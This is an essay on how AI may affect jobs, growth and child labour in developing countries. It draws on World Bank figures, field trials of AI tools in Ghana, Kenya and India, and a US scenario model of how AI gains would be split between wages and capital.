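In late 2026, AI systems write software, solve mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve, and carry out long series of tasks with little supervision. Robots are less advanced. Musk said at Davos that Optimus robots were doing simple tasks in a Tesla factory. He expected them to do more complex factory work by the end of 2026 and to be on sale to the public by the end of 2027. It is much harder to make a robot that can weed a sloping half-acre of maize at a price the farmer could afford.

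### Jobs and growth in developing countries

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) examines what AI means for the 6.8 billion people in low- and middle-income countries. It draws on a measure of how far generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, could do the tasks in each job. Researchers have applied this measure to 137 countries. They expect AI to replace workers where it could do most of their job, and to make them more productive where it could do some of it. The table adds a figure for rich countries from the World Bank's press release (2026), and the last row gives the remainder.

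| Share of existing jobs | Developing countries | Rich countries |
|---|---|---|
| At risk of automation by generative AI | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Likely to gain in productivity | 16.2% | 18.7% |
| Little affected | 79.3% | 67.1% |

These shares describe what AI could do and don't forecast layoffs. But they show that today's AI can affect little of the work in poor countries. A mother who transplants rice or a father who herds cattle is almost certainly in the last row. AI won't take their jobs soon or do much to raise their pay directly.

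AI also looks likely to raise growth more in rich countries than in developing ones. In the most optimistic scenario that the World Bank reports, AI raises potential growth in the 2020s from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent a year in developing countries, and from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent in rich ones. If those rates lasted ten years, developing economies would be about 8 per cent larger than without AI, and rich economies about 26 per cent larger. If the extremely poor, who consume $1.95 a day on average, shared fully in that 8 per cent, they would consume $2.11, still far below the $3.00 poverty line. Developing countries would gain more if they used AI more widely, since the World Bank attributes about two thirds of the gap in productivity gains to rich countries' higher adoption.

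AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies did. The steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, whereas middle-income countries produced half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. But by April 2025, only 0.7 per cent of internet users in low-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 4.7 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and nearly 25 per cent in high-income ones. Many people in the poorest countries are not online at all, so the share of the whole population using ChatGPT there is even lower.

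### What the tests have found

Some of the best results so far come from simple tools that work on an ordinary phone. In Telangana, the Indian state where villages tried the rice seeders, AI weather forecasts led some farmers to raise their spending on the farm by as much as a third and others to save up to $560. An app called Nuru, which can work offline, diagnosed diseased leaves better than government farm advisers. In a randomised trial at 40 Kenyan health facilities, mothers who could use a chatbot called PROMPTS learned more and sought care more often for themselves and their children.

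The most striking result for children comes from Ghana, where a maths tutor called Rori, which works by text message on basic phones, produced nearly a year's worth of learning in eight months for about $5 per pupil. Pupils used it for two half-hour sessions a week, or roughly 35 hours in all. A year's worth of learning can be modest where schools teach badly, and 89 per cent of 10-year-olds in sub-Saharan Africa cannot read and understand a simple text. Even so, few school programmes achieve as much at that cost.

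Other trials went less well. A WhatsApp assistant for small businesses in Kenya helped only those that were already doing well, because their owners were better at choosing which advice to follow. If that pattern is common, AI advice could widen the gap between a village's more successful farmers and its poorest. A diagnostic tool in Nigeria, trained on data from rich countries, recommended far too many laboratory tests. A tool for detecting eye damage caused by diabetes rejected more than a fifth of the photographs nurses took because the clinics were poorly lit.

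The World Bank says AI could help developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, but only if they have electricity, internet access, skills and sound institutions. In rural sub-Saharan Africa, 32 per cent of schools lack regular electricity and 68 per cent lack a consistent internet connection. Only one of the 25 low-income countries, Rwanda, has published a national AI strategy. The Bank concedes that definitive evidence of faster growth, better jobs or better services at scale is hard to find, so its claim rests on a few good pilots and a theory of how they might spread. Of the articles the Bank counted on AI in health care, only 0.2 per cent measured the effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

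### A third more output and the same total pay

The best available model of how AI might divide income covers the United States. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) traces the effects to 2030 under three sets of assumptions, without assigning them probabilities. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to an AI company, but it states its assumptions in enough detail for others to change them.

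The model treats the economy as a large collection of tasks, each done by people or by capital. AI takes over some tasks in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and helps people do others. Displaced workers take time to find jobs elsewhere. In the extreme scenario, AI affects 30 per cent of all tasks by 2030, or about half of those that cognitive workers do now. It more than doubles productivity on those tasks, usually does them without a person, and creates no new tasks for people.

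| In 2030, compared with no AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total income from labour | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total income from capital | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
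| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The third row is surprising. In the extreme case, workers receive 45 per cent of an economy 1.32 times as large as it would be without AI. This equals about 60 per cent of the smaller economy's output (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60), which is what they would have received without AI. Almost all the extra output goes to the owners of capital. The figures are adjusted for prices, so they already include the benefit to workers of cheaper goods.

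Suppose output without AI is 100 per family, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to owners. With extreme AI, output rises to 132, wages stay at 60, and owners receive 72. Two families in this example own no capital.

The first family lives on the average wage, which stays at 60, though hardly any real family would experience this. If the earner is a builder, the wage rises to about 80. A clerk who keeps her job earns 53, and one who loses it earns nothing.

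The second family cannot work and lives on a government payment of 10. If the government only protects the payment from inflation, the family still gets 10, although the economy is a third richer. If the government keeps the payment at a tenth of output per family, the family gets 13.2.

The government could do much more by taxing the owners' extra income of 32 at 25 per cent, which would raise 8 per family if it did not discourage investment. Shared equally, the money would lift the first family from 60 to 68 and the second from 10 to 18, but it would not replace the clerk's lost wage. Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring cognitive workers' total income would take about 9 per cent of GDP, roughly as much as the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare, and would still leave everyone else more than 20 per cent ahead.

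The finding that total labour income barely changes depends partly on the assumption about how quickly the economy can add capital, such as data centres. When Korinek and colleagues make capital much harder to add, output in the extreme scenario rises by only 21.3 per cent and the labour share falls to 41.2 per cent, leaving total labour income about a sixth lower than without AI. When capital is unlimited at the usual rate of return, labour income is about a sixth higher. Wages took a long time to rise in early nineteenth-century Britain, which shows that the case where capital is added slowly can last.

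The most hopeful number in the table for poor families is the 34 per cent rise for people who work with their hands. Demand for building, repair and care rises as the economy gets richer, and only people can do this work. The model excludes rapid advances in robotics, so this gain depends on robots staying roughly as they are, whereas Musk's abundance depends on robots improving rapidly. If cheap robots could build and repair, prices would fall further, but builders could end up in the same position as clerks.

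The same row does not directly apply to a labourer in Telangana. In the model, wages for American manual workers rise because American output rises. Her wages would rise only if some of the resulting demand reached India or if Indian output also grew.

### How fast, and at whose expense

Economists have drawn different lessons from these scenarios. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, stresses that a smaller share of a much larger economy need not make workers poorer. Using the model's code, he extended the scenarios to ten years and found that workers as a group would need compensation only in the modest scenario. Weak AI can therefore be worse for workers than strong AI, because it displaces them without producing much to compensate them with.

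He also thinks the adjustment would be easier than Korinek and colleagues suggest. A retiring accountant need not retrain as a nurse if a young person who would have been an accountant becomes a nurse instead. Bootmaking shrank this way in Victorian Britain. Governments could also tax consumption instead of wages. If workers receive 45 per cent of income and account for 45 per cent of consumption, each dollar of tax moved from wages to consumption saves them a dollar and costs them 45 cents, so moving taxes worth 5 per cent of GDP would save workers 2.75 per cent of GDP.

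The tax change would do little for the poor in developing countries, and might hurt them. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, more than half of workers are self-employed, and many probably pay no tax on their earnings. A smallholder would gain nothing from a cut in wage tax but would pay more for soap and cooking oil. Tabarrok accepts that people without jobs would still need payments.

His examples of governments finding large sums quickly are mixed evidence too. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 per cent of GDP in 2020, which shows that a rich state can support displaced workers in an emergency. His other example is the roughly 5 per cent of GDP that Britain paid when it abolished slavery, all of which went to the slaveowners and none to the people they had enslaved. This shows that a government can afford to compensate people who have political power, which hand weavers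 and sharecroppers lacked.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, agree that AI's abilities are increasing very rapidly, but consider economic growth above 10 per cent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5 per cent is a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies. Growth of 4.7 per cent a year would double incomes in 15 years, while 16.6 per cent would multiply them by ten.

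They argue that double-digit growth needs five things at once: fast automation across the whole economy, continued heavy spending on the things AI can make, enough buyers and investment, no hugely destructive cyberattacks, and explosive technological progress from automated research. The second is probably the least obvious. As automated goods become cheap, people may spend more of their money on things that still need human attention or scarce land, and those parts of the economy would then limit overall growth.

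The fifth condition seems stronger than necessary for a short burst of growth. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 15 per cent in a single year, and faster research contributes very little of it. Moll and Imas have the better case on whether such a rate could last for a decade. They have also bet that American growth per person will stay below 15 per cent in every year through 2033.

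The dispute matters less for the extremely poor than it might seem. Developing countries already grow at about 4 per cent a year on average, a rate close to what Moll and Imas call massive for a rich country, yet extreme poverty has almost stopped falling. Even very fast growth in America would reach a family in rural Nigeria only through trade, investment, aid, migration or useful technology.

### Proposals for sharing the gains

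Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* sets out policies for different levels of disruption. For the milder cases, it proposes more generous unemployment insurance, with extra help for the industries affected and for basic needs. If AI put unprecedented numbers of people out of work, Anthropic would look to new taxes and new ways of sharing the revenue. These might include a basic income (a regular payment to everyone) or a sovereign wealth fund (assets the state owns on the public's behalf). Companies might also give people shares. Anthropic says it is less certain about this case.

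Shared ownership addresses the problem in the table most directly, because the extra income goes to capital. In Basu and Van's model, giving working families a modest share of profits can also be enough to end child labour.

All of these schemes are national, however, and most leading AI companies are based in the United States or China, whose governments could most easily tax them. Unemployment insurance does not help a smallholder who has no employer, and an American basic income would not help her children unless the United States chose to pay it abroad.

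Proposals for sharing between countries mostly concern access to technology. The World Bank wants poor countries to begin with existing tools and adapt them to local languages and conditions, often by building on models that companies release for anyone to modify. It advises governments to avoid tax rules that encourage firms to replace workers with AI. It is also trying, with partners, to bring electricity to 300 million people in sub-Saharan Africa by 2030. Amodei writes that AI companies and the governments of rich countries have a moral duty to see that poor countries are not left out.

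Giving poor people money would be more direct. The 811 million people in extreme poverty consume, on average, about $1.05 a day less than the poverty line. Filling that gap exactly would take roughly $310 billion a year, and less at market exchange rates, because prices are lower where they live. That is less than half of what the biggest American AI companies expect to spend on infrastructure in 2026, which is over $750 billion.

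The real cost would be higher, because no government can find each poor person and pay them exactly what they lack. AI has not solved that problem yet. In Bangladesh, an algorithm using mobile phone data identified poor households less accurately than traditional methods. The larger obstacle is political, since voters in rich countries would have to agree to the payments every year.

### Family farms and chores

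A chatbot can't weed, herd goats or scare birds, so AI's effect on children's farm work will be small until robots are cheap and tough enough for small plots. If that happens, families would probably rent them by the hour, as they rent tractors, and the effect on children would again depend on whether families planted more land.

Forecasts could have a similar effect without any machine. A farmer who expects good rain and spends a third more on the farm may plant more, and someone will have to weed and harvest it. It is not known whether children did this work in Telangana. For the farmers who saved money, the forecasts could instead have reduced child labour. They saved up to $560, about three times what Ecuador's cash transfer paid in a year, and that transfer kept some children out of paid work. But the average saving was smaller, and cash transfers have reduced children's farm work less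 than their paid work.

At home, children cook, clean, carry water and look after younger children. Musk mentions a robot that could look after children, but families without reliable electricity will be among the last to own one. Better health care may help sooner. When a mother is ill, an older daughter often has to take over her work, so a chatbot that gets mothers to a clinic earlier could spare some girls a few days' absence from school. This is a guess, because the Kenyan trial measured whether mothers sought care and did not track what their daughters did.

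### What an education will be worth

AI might help working children most through schooling, though it could also do some harm there. Many working children attend school but have fallen behind, and an hour a week with an AI tutor on a basic phone would fit around farm work better than extra classes would. Parents also have more reason to keep paying for uniforms and transport if their child is learning. This is plausible but unproven, because the Ghanaian result covers learning but not hours of work. AI can also weaken learning, and the World Bank notes early signs that students use it in place of their own thinking.

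The earnings that parents expect from education also matter, as they did near the garment factories of Bangladesh. Call centres and software firms have offered families who could afford secondary school the prospect of good jobs, but these jobs are the most exposed to AI. In India, job advertisements fell for the white-collar occupations that AI can most easily take over, especially for beginners. One large freelance platform reported that work outsourced to developing countries fell by 39 per cent in 2025, though some studies find that AI has had no measurable effect and others suggest it could increase outsourcing.

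If a daughter's secondary schooling no longer leads to an office job, poor parents have less reason to pay for it. Chinese parents responded to industrial robots by investing more in their children's education, but they could borrow. AI may also lower the qualifications that some jobs require, for example by letting a nurse with a screening tool do part of a specialist's work. That would favour a few years of useful schooling, which a poor family can manage more easily than a long and expensive education. The World Bank's evidence covers job advertisements and job counts, so it does not show whether parents have changed their plans.

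### Mines, data work and inspectors

AI also creates work in developing countries. Chips and data centres need minerals, several of which come mainly from these countries, and demand for the minerals is growing with the industry.

The effect on children would depend on the type of mine. A large mine with heavy machinery has little use for a 12-year-old. In a small mine where people dig, carry and sort by hand, a child can do many of the jobs, much as breaker boys once sorted coal in Pennsylvania. Higher prices could therefore increase child labour by bringing more small mines into production. They could also raise miners' pay and let some miners keep their children at school. Both effects are inferences from the earlier cases, and their relative size probably varies from mine to mine. Foreign buyers might insist on adult labour, as clothing retailers did in Bangladesh, but ore from many small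 pits is easily mixed before it reaches them.

People in poorer countries also prepare the data used to train AI, for example by labelling what an image contains. In Kenya in 2023, some of the workers who did this for leading AI models earned between $1.32 and $2.00 an hour, when the legal minimum wage was about $1.20. That is poor pay for work the industry depends on, though an adult who gets eight hours of work earns over $10 a day, more than many farm families live on. The work needs only a computer and an internet connection, so even if a platform checks the account holder's age, someone else may be using the account. A teenager could do this work after school or instead of attending school.

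AI might help governments enforce the law. In Brazil, federal auditors use it to predict which local governments are most likely to be corrupt, so they can concentrate their audits there. A labour inspectorate with good records of past violations could choose which workplaces to inspect in the same way. This would work best for factories, shops and registered farms, where minimum-age laws have had most of their effect anyway, and would seldom lead inspectors to children working on their parents' plots.

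Punishing violations has sometimes been harder than finding them. In India, few of the violations that inspectors found led to convictions. Better predictions would have helped inspectors find more violations, but punishing them requires prosecutors, judges and inspectors who refuse bribes. AI might help the courts a little, since Kenya's judiciary has used it to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to mediators and reduce its backlog.
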